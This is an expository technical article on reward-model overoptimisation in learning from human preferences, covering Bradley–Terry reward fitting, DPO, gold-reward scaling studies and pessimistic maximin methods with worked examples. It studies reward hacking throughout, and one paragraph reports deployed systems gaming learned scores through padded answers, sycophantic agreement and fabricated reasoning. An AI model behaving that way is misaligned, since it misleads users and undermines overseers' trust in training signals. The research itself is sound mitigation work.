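# Pessimism and adversarially chosen reward models in learning from human preferences

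## How a policy comes to exploit a reward learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it to a model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions, largely because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They first use a large collection of comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

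A reward model's score is an estimate based on a limited number of comparisons, and it can be badly wrong for kinds of answers that rarely appeared in them. Training for a high score tends to find the answers that the reward model scores too highly, so past some point the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Pessimism is a family of remedies, borrowed from an older branch of reinforcement learning, that judge a language model by a low estimate of its reward that is still consistent with the comparisons, instead of by the best estimate.

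### Prompts, responses and labelled pairs

A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$; here it is usually a language model. Preference training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt, commonly from the reference policy, and a person marks the better one. Each record holds the prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$.

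*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human preference judgements. Models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred the second. They probably chose it for its accuracy, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a single comparison fits all three explanations equally well.

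To turn choices into numbers, most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

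Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win a comparison. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

Developers estimate the reward by maximum likelihood. Among the reward functions that their model can represent, they look for the one under which the recorded choices were most probable:

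$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Practitioners take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the compared pairs. The result $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, which the policy will maximise in place of the true reward.

### The objective, its solution and DPO

The usual training objective is the expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the reference policy:

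$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and the number $\beta > 0$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

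This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

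The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The expression to minimise can be written as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) - \log Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when the two distributions are equal, the optimum is $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, if one response scores 5 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 148, even if the 5-point difference is an error in the learned reward.

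Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers therefore approximate the solution, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. A cruder alternative, best-of-$n$ sampling, draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

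Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a likelihood written entirely in terms of policies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise it. Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give to the response. DPO then minimises

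$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Each training step raises the probability of winning responses and lowers that of losing ones, with more weight on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. Training still estimates a reward, now as the implicit score $s_\theta$. This score is fitted to the same comparisons with the same likelihood, so it can be just as wrong where comparisons are scarce.

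### Three responses and 102 comparisons

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. People compared A with B 100 times and preferred A 70 times. They compared C with B twice and preferred C both times.

The estimated win rates against B are 0.7 for A and 1 for C. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set the reward of B to zero. The maximum-likelihood reward of A is then $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. For C, the likelihood keeps growing as the reward grows, so no finite reward maximizes it. Training a real reward model would raise C's score until some limit on the model or on training stopped it. Maximum likelihood therefore ranks C first by a wide margin, based on only two judgements.

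Using a lower confidence limit on the win rate reverses the order. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the win rate at which a record at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. For C, solving $p^2 = 0.05$ gives a limit of about 0.22. The limit for A is about 0.62. Converted into rewards, these limits put A about 0.49 above B and C about 1.24 below B.

The cost of ignoring this depends on what C is really like. Suppose that C in truth beats B only 30% of the time, so that its two straight wins were a 9% accident, and that the estimate for A is exactly right. Suppose also that the reward model has a ceiling of 5, which C reaches, and that the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, roughly the shares in which they appear in the comparisons. The closed-form solution then gives these policies as $\beta$ falls:

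| Policy | Probability of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| $\beta = 4$ | 3% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 9% | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 47% | 2.68 | −0.09 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 99% | 4.94 | −0.83 |

The true reward rises a little while the extra probability goes mostly to A, then falls below its starting point. The proxy reward climbs throughout. When the lower limits replace the estimates, the policy at $\beta = 0.5$ gives A 72% of the time and C less than 0.1% of the time, and the true reward is 0.61.

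### Why the maximum lands on an overestimate

The example holds even if the reward model is unbiased. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, and each one's score is its true reward plus an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors have mean zero, but the top-scoring response has an expected error of about 3.2, because the response with the largest error gets the highest score. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

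Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, made the point exact. Let $f$ be the true objective, $\hat f$ the estimate, $y^*$ the best choice under $f$ and $\hat y$ the choice that maximises $\hat f$. For any third choice $y$, the loss splits as

$$f(y^*) - f(\hat y) = [f(y^*) - f(y)] + [f(y) - \hat f(y)] + [\hat f(y) - \hat f(\hat y)] + [\hat f(\hat y) - f(\hat y)].$$

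The bracket $\hat f(y) - \hat f(\hat y)$ is never positive, because $\hat y$ has the highest estimate of all, and dropping it gives

$$f(y^*) - f(\hat y) \le [f(y^*) - f(y)] + [f(y) - \hat f(y)] + \sup_{y'}\,[\hat f(y') - f(y')].$$

Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good response is not underestimated, since $y$ can be that response. But overestimates do harm wherever they occur, because the supremum is taken over every response the learner might pick. In the example, if $y = $ A, the bound is just the overestimate of C, because A is the best response and its estimate is exact.

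Buckman and colleagues also argue that the worst case is close to the normal case. Most real tasks have very many bad policies and few good ones, and the data leave the value of most of them uncertain. Some of the uncertain policies will look excellent by luck, and a policy picked for that reason is probably one of the many bad ones. They argue this informally, but cite as evidence the overestimation that researchers have widely seen in reinforcement learning benchmarks, usually alongside poor performance.

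### Measuring the effect with a gold reward

Checking whether a highly optimised policy has really improved takes many human labels. To avoid collecting these, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model that could score any response. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. They sampled pairs of responses, labelled the one with the higher gold score as the winner, and collected 100,000 comparisons, holding back a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

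The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{init}})}$ as the distance from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

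Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL distance as the smaller one. A KL penalty during PPO stopped the policy earlier on the same curve and gave no measurable improvement in gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

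The fall in the gold score is more informative than the gap between the scores. If the proxy were the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward would raise the expected gold score by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$. This is less than a point but still positive, so such noise could explain the gap but not the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. In the A/B/C example, too, the error is concentrated where there are few comparisons.

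One limit of the design is that the gold model and the proxies are all built on GPT-3, so their errors may be correlated in a way that the errors of human judgements and reward models are not. The design also treats the gold score as the truth, which leaves out systematic error by human raters.

DPO shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments of the responses in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rise and fall in the score than for the particular formula.

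These models are now several generations old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they searched for the $n$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-$n$ sampling gave the highest gold score. That peak score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only about 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The data rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but for the smallest proxies they hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$.

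Aouad and colleagues derive the slow growth from a model in which true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits each prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of that many draws exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. A policy at KL distance $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Once $K$ passes about $\log(pM)$, any rise in the proxy reward above the first limit is therefore overestimation, however large the reward model is.

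In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey recent cases from working systems in which training raised a learned score through padded answers, agreement with the user's stated views or fabricated reasoning. They too say the problem arises in regions of the output space that the reward model's training data barely represented.

### The pessimism principle

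The remedy, pessimism, comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must learn a policy from a fixed log of past actions and rewards, such as hospital records. Ordinary reinforcement learning often does well with optimism. The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has little data on, tries them, and corrects the estimate if they turn out worse than estimated. An offline algorithm can't make that correction because it can't try new actions. Buckman and colleagues describe the alternative: "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be."

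Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, implemented this by flipping the sign of the bonus, so that it became an uncertainty penalty. For a single choice of response, as in RLHF, the argument takes three lines. Let $\Gamma(x,y)$ be a penalty large enough that, with high probability, $|\hat r - r^*| \le \Gamma$ for every prompt and response at once. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy, and let $\hat\pi$ maximise the penalised score $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r - \Gamma]$. Then for any comparator policy $\pi$, meaning any policy against which one cares to measure the result,

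$$\begin{aligned}
J(\hat\pi) &\ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - \Gamma] && \text{(the penalised score never exceeds the truth)}\\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - \Gamma] && (\hat\pi \text{ maximises it)}\\
&\ge J(\pi) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Gamma] && \text{(and it falls short by at most } 2\Gamma).
\end{aligned}$$

The suboptimality gap $J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$ is therefore at most $2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Gamma]$, which depends only on the uncertainty about the comparator. Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Gamma] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Gamma]$. The added term is the uncertainty about the chosen policy, and maximising $\hat r$ can lead the algorithm to choose the policy for which that uncertainty is greatest. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss "spurious correlation". They call the part caused by poor data on the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty" and show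 that no algorithm can remove it for a class of problems with linear structure. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates spurious correlation with a case much like A and C, in which a poor but uncertain action has the highest estimate and choosing by the lower confidence bound recovers the best action.

Buckman and colleagues vary the degree of pessimism by multiplying the penalty by a number between 0 and 1. Raising this number from 0 to 1 removes the term for the policy with the most uncertainty from their guarantee, but doubles the term for uncertainty about a good policy. They expect the best setting to lie in between. They also show that penalising a policy for straying from the one that produced the data is a crude special case of penalising uncertainty, because it treats all departures alike, even those towards responses with plentiful data.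 For reward models, the pessimistic value can also come from a confidence set, which contains all reward functions that fit the comparisons well enough.

Pessimism is not always the best way to use a fixed dataset. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied a pessimistic rule that picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound. When the best action makes up more than half of the data, copying the most frequent action does better, and its error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. When the best action's share is smaller, the pessimistic rule's error shrinks at the best possible rate.

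Developers who can get new labels have another defence. They can sample from the current policy, collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve, under simplifying assumptions they had not tested, that spreading a distance $d$ over $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Pessimism is for cases where developers have only the existing comparisons.

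### Coverage

How much a fixed set of comparisons can support depends on how well it covers the responses a policy would give. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, who carried the offline theory over to language models, measure this with the coverage coefficient

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

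the expected ratio of the policy's probability to the data's, where the responses in the data come from the reference policy. The reference policy itself has coefficient 1. A policy that always gives a response of data probability 0.01 has coefficient $1/0.01 = 100$. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the largest ratio instead of the expected one, which is never smaller. Up to a scale and a shift, $C^\pi$ is also the chi-squared divergence, the basis of a penalty stricter than KL.

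The coefficient converts accuracy on the data into accuracy on the policy. Let $e$ be the error of the proxy reward, once a convention such as "B is worth zero" has settled the arbitrary shift. Rewriting an average over $\pi$ as a weighted average over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

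In the A/B/C example, the proxy is wrong only about C, by 5.85. Since C has data probability 0.01, the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses is 0.585, which might seem acceptable. For the policy that always gives C, the bound is $\sqrt{100}\times 0.585 = 5.85$, which is exactly the proxy's error on that policy. For the policy that always gives A, the coefficient is about 2 and the bound is 0.84.

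A method needs only single-policy coverage if the number of comparisons required to match a comparator grows with that comparator's coefficient alone. It needs all-policy coverage if the number grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the learner might choose. In the example, the coefficient that matters for matching the policy that always gives A is about 2 under single-policy coverage and 100 under all-policy coverage, even though that policy never gives C. Methods that maximise the estimate generally need all-policy coverage, because any badly covered policy may be the one with the inflated score. Pessimistic methods can work with single-policy coverage. Their guarantee holds for every comparator at once, including the reference policy, so training cannot leave the model much worse than it began.

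The difference is very large for language models. If a response has 100 tokens (word fragments), each with probability one half under the reference policy, its probability is $2^{-100}$, so a policy that always gave that response would have a coefficient of about $10^{30}$. No dataset covers every such policy, but a dataset can cover more modest comparators. A policy that gives only the better half of the reference policy's responses, in their original proportions, has a coefficient of 2, and one that gives only the best 1% has a coefficient of 100.

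Pessimism can also reject a rare response that really is good. Even if C's true rate of beating B were 95 in 100, two wins would still put its lower limit at 0.22, and a pessimistic rule would still choose A. Telling whether C was excellent or just lucky would require more comparisons involving C, made by people who did not share a systematic error in its favour.

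## Optimising against the worst reward in a confidence set

Pessimism needs a rule for how low a reward the comparisons still allow. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, build a plausible reward set, which contains the reward functions that the comparisons do not rule out. They then choose the policy whose value is highest under the reward function in the set that is worst for it. This is the maximin objective. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, it measures every policy against a fixed baseline $\mu$:

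$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\; \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\big).$$

The worst reward function in the confidence set can differ between policies. Taking the minimum over the set lowers a policy's estimated value only slightly if its responses have been compared often, but can lower it a lot if the policy relies on a rarely compared response.

### Linear rewards and an ellipsoid

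Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. In a language model, $\phi$ would be the output of the last hidden layer, and $\theta$ would be the final layer that turns this output into a score.

Each comparison gives information only about the difference $z_i$ between the features of its two responses. The matrix

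$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top$$

records how much the compared responses differed in each direction. It also defines a distance between weight vectors, $\|\theta-\theta'\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{(\theta-\theta')^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta')}$. This is the root-mean-square disagreement between the two reward functions about the pairs in the data. The plausible set contains the weights within a distance $f$ of the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$:

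$$\Theta = \big\{\theta : \|\theta-\hat\theta\|_\Sigma \le f\big\}, \qquad f = \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$C$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The set is an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions with many informative comparisons and long in directions with few. Zhu and colleagues also add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$ so that it is invertible even when the comparisons don't cover every direction.

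The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the reward differences that the model allows. The slope is 0.25 at a difference of zero and about 0.0066 at a difference of 5. When one response almost always wins, another win gives little information about how much higher its reward is, so the confidence set has to be wider.

The true weights $\theta^*$ lie in this set with probability at least $1-\delta$, for the following reason. Write $\ell$ for the average negative log-likelihood and $\Delta = \hat\theta-\theta^*$ for the error. Maximum likelihood minimises $\ell$, so $\ell(\hat\theta)\le\ell(\theta^*)$. But $\ell$ curves upwards around $\theta^*$, adding at least $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ up to a constant factor. The loss at $\hat\theta$ can be the lower of the two only if the slope of $\ell$ at $\theta^*$ offsets this rise, which gives

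$$\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; |\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top\Delta| \;\le\; \|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma.$$

The slope at the truth is an average of $n$ independent errors with mean zero, one for each label. With high probability its size is at most a constant times $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. Dividing by $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ gives the radius $f$.

For an ellipsoid, the inner minimisation has a closed form. Let $u_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-v$ be the average features of a policy's responses minus the features $v$ of the baseline. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving $\theta$ within the ellipsoid can lower $\theta^\top u_\pi$ by at most $f\|u_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, and one point on its surface achieves this. Therefore

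$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\theta^\top u_\pi \;=\; \hat\theta^\top u_\pi \;-\; f\sqrt{u_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}u_\pi}.$$

A policy's pessimistic value is its estimated value minus a width. The width is large when the policy's responses differ from the baseline in ways that the compared responses rarely differed from each other.

### An instance where the greedy policy keeps failing

Zhu and colleagues prove that this subtraction can matter for any number of comparisons. In their example, one prompt has four responses, each described by two traits. The first trait lowers the reward by 1 and the second raises it by 0.1.

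| Response | Traits | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| D | both | −0.9 |
| E | first only | −1 |
| F | neither | 0 |
| G | second only | 0.1 |

Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between D and E, and one is between E and F. E wins that single comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the first trait a positive weight, and the greedy policy picks D or E, which is worse than G by at least 1. The proof multiplies this probability by one half, for the chance that the comparisons of D with E split close to their expected shares. The expected suboptimality gap therefore stays above 0.1 as $n$ grows. The theorem is stated for every $n>1$, but the proof covers only $n>500$.

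If F is the baseline, its pessimistic value is exactly zero. The width for E is $f\sqrt n$. Because the radius $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, this width never shrinks, which is appropriate because E's standing against F rests on one comparison. Whenever the true weights lie in the set, the pessimistic values of D and E are no higher than their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the policy chooses F or G and loses at most 0.1. The width for G is about $f$, which does shrink. But D beats E only 52.5% of the time, so with an ordinary one-sided 95% limit, it takes roughly 1,100 comparisons of D with E before G's lower limit typically rises above zero.

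The mix of comparisons in this example changes with $n$, because E and F are compared only once however large $n$ gets. If that pair made up a fixed share of the comparisons, the estimate would converge to the truth and the greedy policy would eventually choose G. The theorem therefore describes data in which many differences are rarely tested, which is a fair description of comparisons between language-model responses.

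G never appears in the data, but the comparisons cover it because it differs from F exactly as D differs from E. A coverage measure based on how often each response appears would give G an infinite coefficient, while the width formula gives it a factor close to 1. This coverage holds only if the two traits contribute independently to the reward. If they interact, comparing D with E is not reliable evidence about G, and realisability fails.

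### The proof for any plausible set

The guarantee does not depend on linear rewards or ellipsoids. Let $\mathcal R$ be any plausible set, write $V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$ for the value of a policy relative to the baseline, and let $\underline V(\pi) = \min_{r\in\mathcal R}V_r(\pi)$. Suppose that the true reward $r^*$ lies in $\mathcal R$ and that $\hat\pi$ maximises $\underline V$. Then for any comparator policy $\pi$,

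$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) &= V_{r^*}(\pi)-V_{r^*}(\hat\pi) && \text{(the baseline cancels)}\\
&\le V_{r^*}(\pi)-\underline V(\hat\pi) && \text{(}r^*\text{ is in the set)}\\
&\le V_{r^*}(\pi)-\underline V(\pi) && (\hat\pi\text{ maximises }\underline V)\\
&= \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[V_{r^*}(\pi)-V_r(\pi)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because both policies have the same baseline. The second holds because the pessimistic value is a minimum over a set containing $r^*$, so it cannot exceed the value under $r^*$. No other step in the proof requires the true reward to be in the set.

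The third line is where single-policy coverage becomes sufficient, because it removes the pessimistic value of $\hat\pi$, which was selected using the data and could be any policy, and leaves only the comparator in the bound. The last line is the most that any plausible reward function can underestimate the true reward on the comparator's responses, and this is small when the comparisons cover the comparator. The second line fails for a greedy policy, so its bound still includes the error on $\hat\pi$.

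In the linear case, $\theta^*$ and the worst $\theta$ are each within $f$ of the estimate, so the gap is at most twice the comparator's width:

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; 2f\,\|u_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons if the comparator's coverage stays fixed. If training finds a policy whose pessimistic value is only within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, the same proof gives a bound that is larger by $\varepsilon$.

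Zhu and colleagues extend the method to people's rankings of $K$ responses. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove guarantees of the same form for this shortcut and for maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking, which gives estimates with lower variance when there are many rankings.

### Sets defined by likelihood

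An ellipsoid suits a linear reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined the set directly by how well each reward function explains the choices. Let $L(r)$ be the log-likelihood of the recorded choices and $\mathcal G$ a class of bounded reward functions, such as those that some neural network can represent. Their plausible set is

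$$\mathcal R = \big\{r\in\mathcal G : L(r)\ge L(\hat r)-\zeta\big\}.$$

The confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the maximum. The required $\zeta$ grows with the logarithm of the number of substantially different preference models in the class. For a linear reward, this logarithm is roughly proportional to the feature dimension $d$.

The three responses A, B and C illustrate such a set. A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons, C beat B in both of its two, and the reward model had a ceiling of 5. The baseline is "always B", so B is worth zero, and $\zeta=3$, which is close to the usual 95% region for two unknown rewards. The lowest plausible reward is 0.33 for A and −1.26 for C, so A is the maximin choice among policies that always give the same response.

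If a policy may mix its responses, the best one gives A 92% of the time and C 8%. When the policy always gives A, the worst reward function uses the whole allowance of 3 to lower A, which leaves C at its ceiling of 5. Giving C a little probability therefore raises the pessimistic value. At the optimum, the worst reward function puts A and C both at 0.42, so the policy has a guaranteed lead of 0.42 over B. If C's true reward is −0.85, as supposed earlier, the policy's actual lead is 0.72, while the greedy policy would trail B by 0.85. A single set for all responses thus penalises the policy as a whole, which is milder than lowering each response's score separately.

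### Why the baseline is necessary

Zhan and colleagues subtract the average reward under a reference distribution from each policy's value, so that shifting all rewards by a constant has no effect. Without this baseline, the inner minimisation could lower every policy's value through such a shift, and the result would depend on how low the reward class allows rewards to go.

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so comparing them tests only the second feature. Without a baseline, the width for the first response includes the untested first feature and grows without limit as the added multiple of the identity matrix shrinks to zero. With the second response as the baseline, the first feature cancels and the width factor is at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline. The choice of baseline can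 affect the final policy as well as the proof, because the worst reward function depends on the policy, and so does the baseline's reward under that function.

Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two distributions that generated the compared responses as the baseline. Because values are measured relative to the baseline, its own value is zero under every reward function, so the maximin policy's pessimistic value is at least zero. If the true reward function lies in the set, the policy's true reward is therefore at least the baseline's. Developers who estimate the baseline's average reward from a sample must allow for an additional error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

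### From fitting choices to matching a policy

The guarantee of Zhan and colleagues for a general reward class has the form

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; c\;\mathcal C(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class. The argument rests on a chain of conversions. A reward function with nearly the best likelihood must predict win probabilities close to the true ones, on average over the kinds of pairs in the data. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same step, stated as a bound on the total variation distance between two preference models. The factor $\kappa$, the inverse of the smallest sigmoid slope, turns an error in win probability into an error in reward difference. It grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

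The coverage coefficient $\mathcal C(\pi)$ then carries the error from the compared pairs to the comparator:

$$\mathcal C(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{V_{r^*}(\pi)-V_r(\pi)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta r^*-\Delta r)^2\big]}}\right\},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward between the two responses of a compared pair. The coefficient is large if some reward function in the class agrees with the truth on the compared pairs but badly undervalues the comparator. When the class contains every possible function and the baseline is the recommended one, $\mathcal C(\pi)$ equals the square root of the largest ratio between the comparator's probability and the data's. A more restricted class can make it much smaller, as with G. For linear rewards, the result recovers that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

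### Coverage of whole responses

In offline reinforcement learning, the data often include a reward for each step, and theorists need only assume that the data cover each step the comparator takes. Preference data usually contain one judgement about a whole sequence of steps, called a trajectory. For a language model, each token is a step and the response is the trajectory.

Data can cover individual steps far better than whole trajectories. In the earlier example of a 100-token response, the ratio between the comparator's probability and the data's is only 2 at each step, but about $10^{30}$ for the whole response. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that such an exponential difference can arise for any number of steps. It also proves that with good per-step coverage alone, every algorithm's worst-case gap stays above a constant, even with unlimited comparisons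 and a true reward that is a sum over steps.

For example, each answer could have two sentences, each either plain or technical. The data compare only plain-then-technical answers with technical-then-plain ones, in equal numbers, and people choose each equally often. Each style appears half the time in each position, so the data cover the individual steps well. But people would also choose evenly whether plain sentences were better in both positions or technical ones were, so the data cannot show whether the best answer is entirely plain or entirely technical. More comparisons of the same kind would not resolve this, but rating each sentence separately would.

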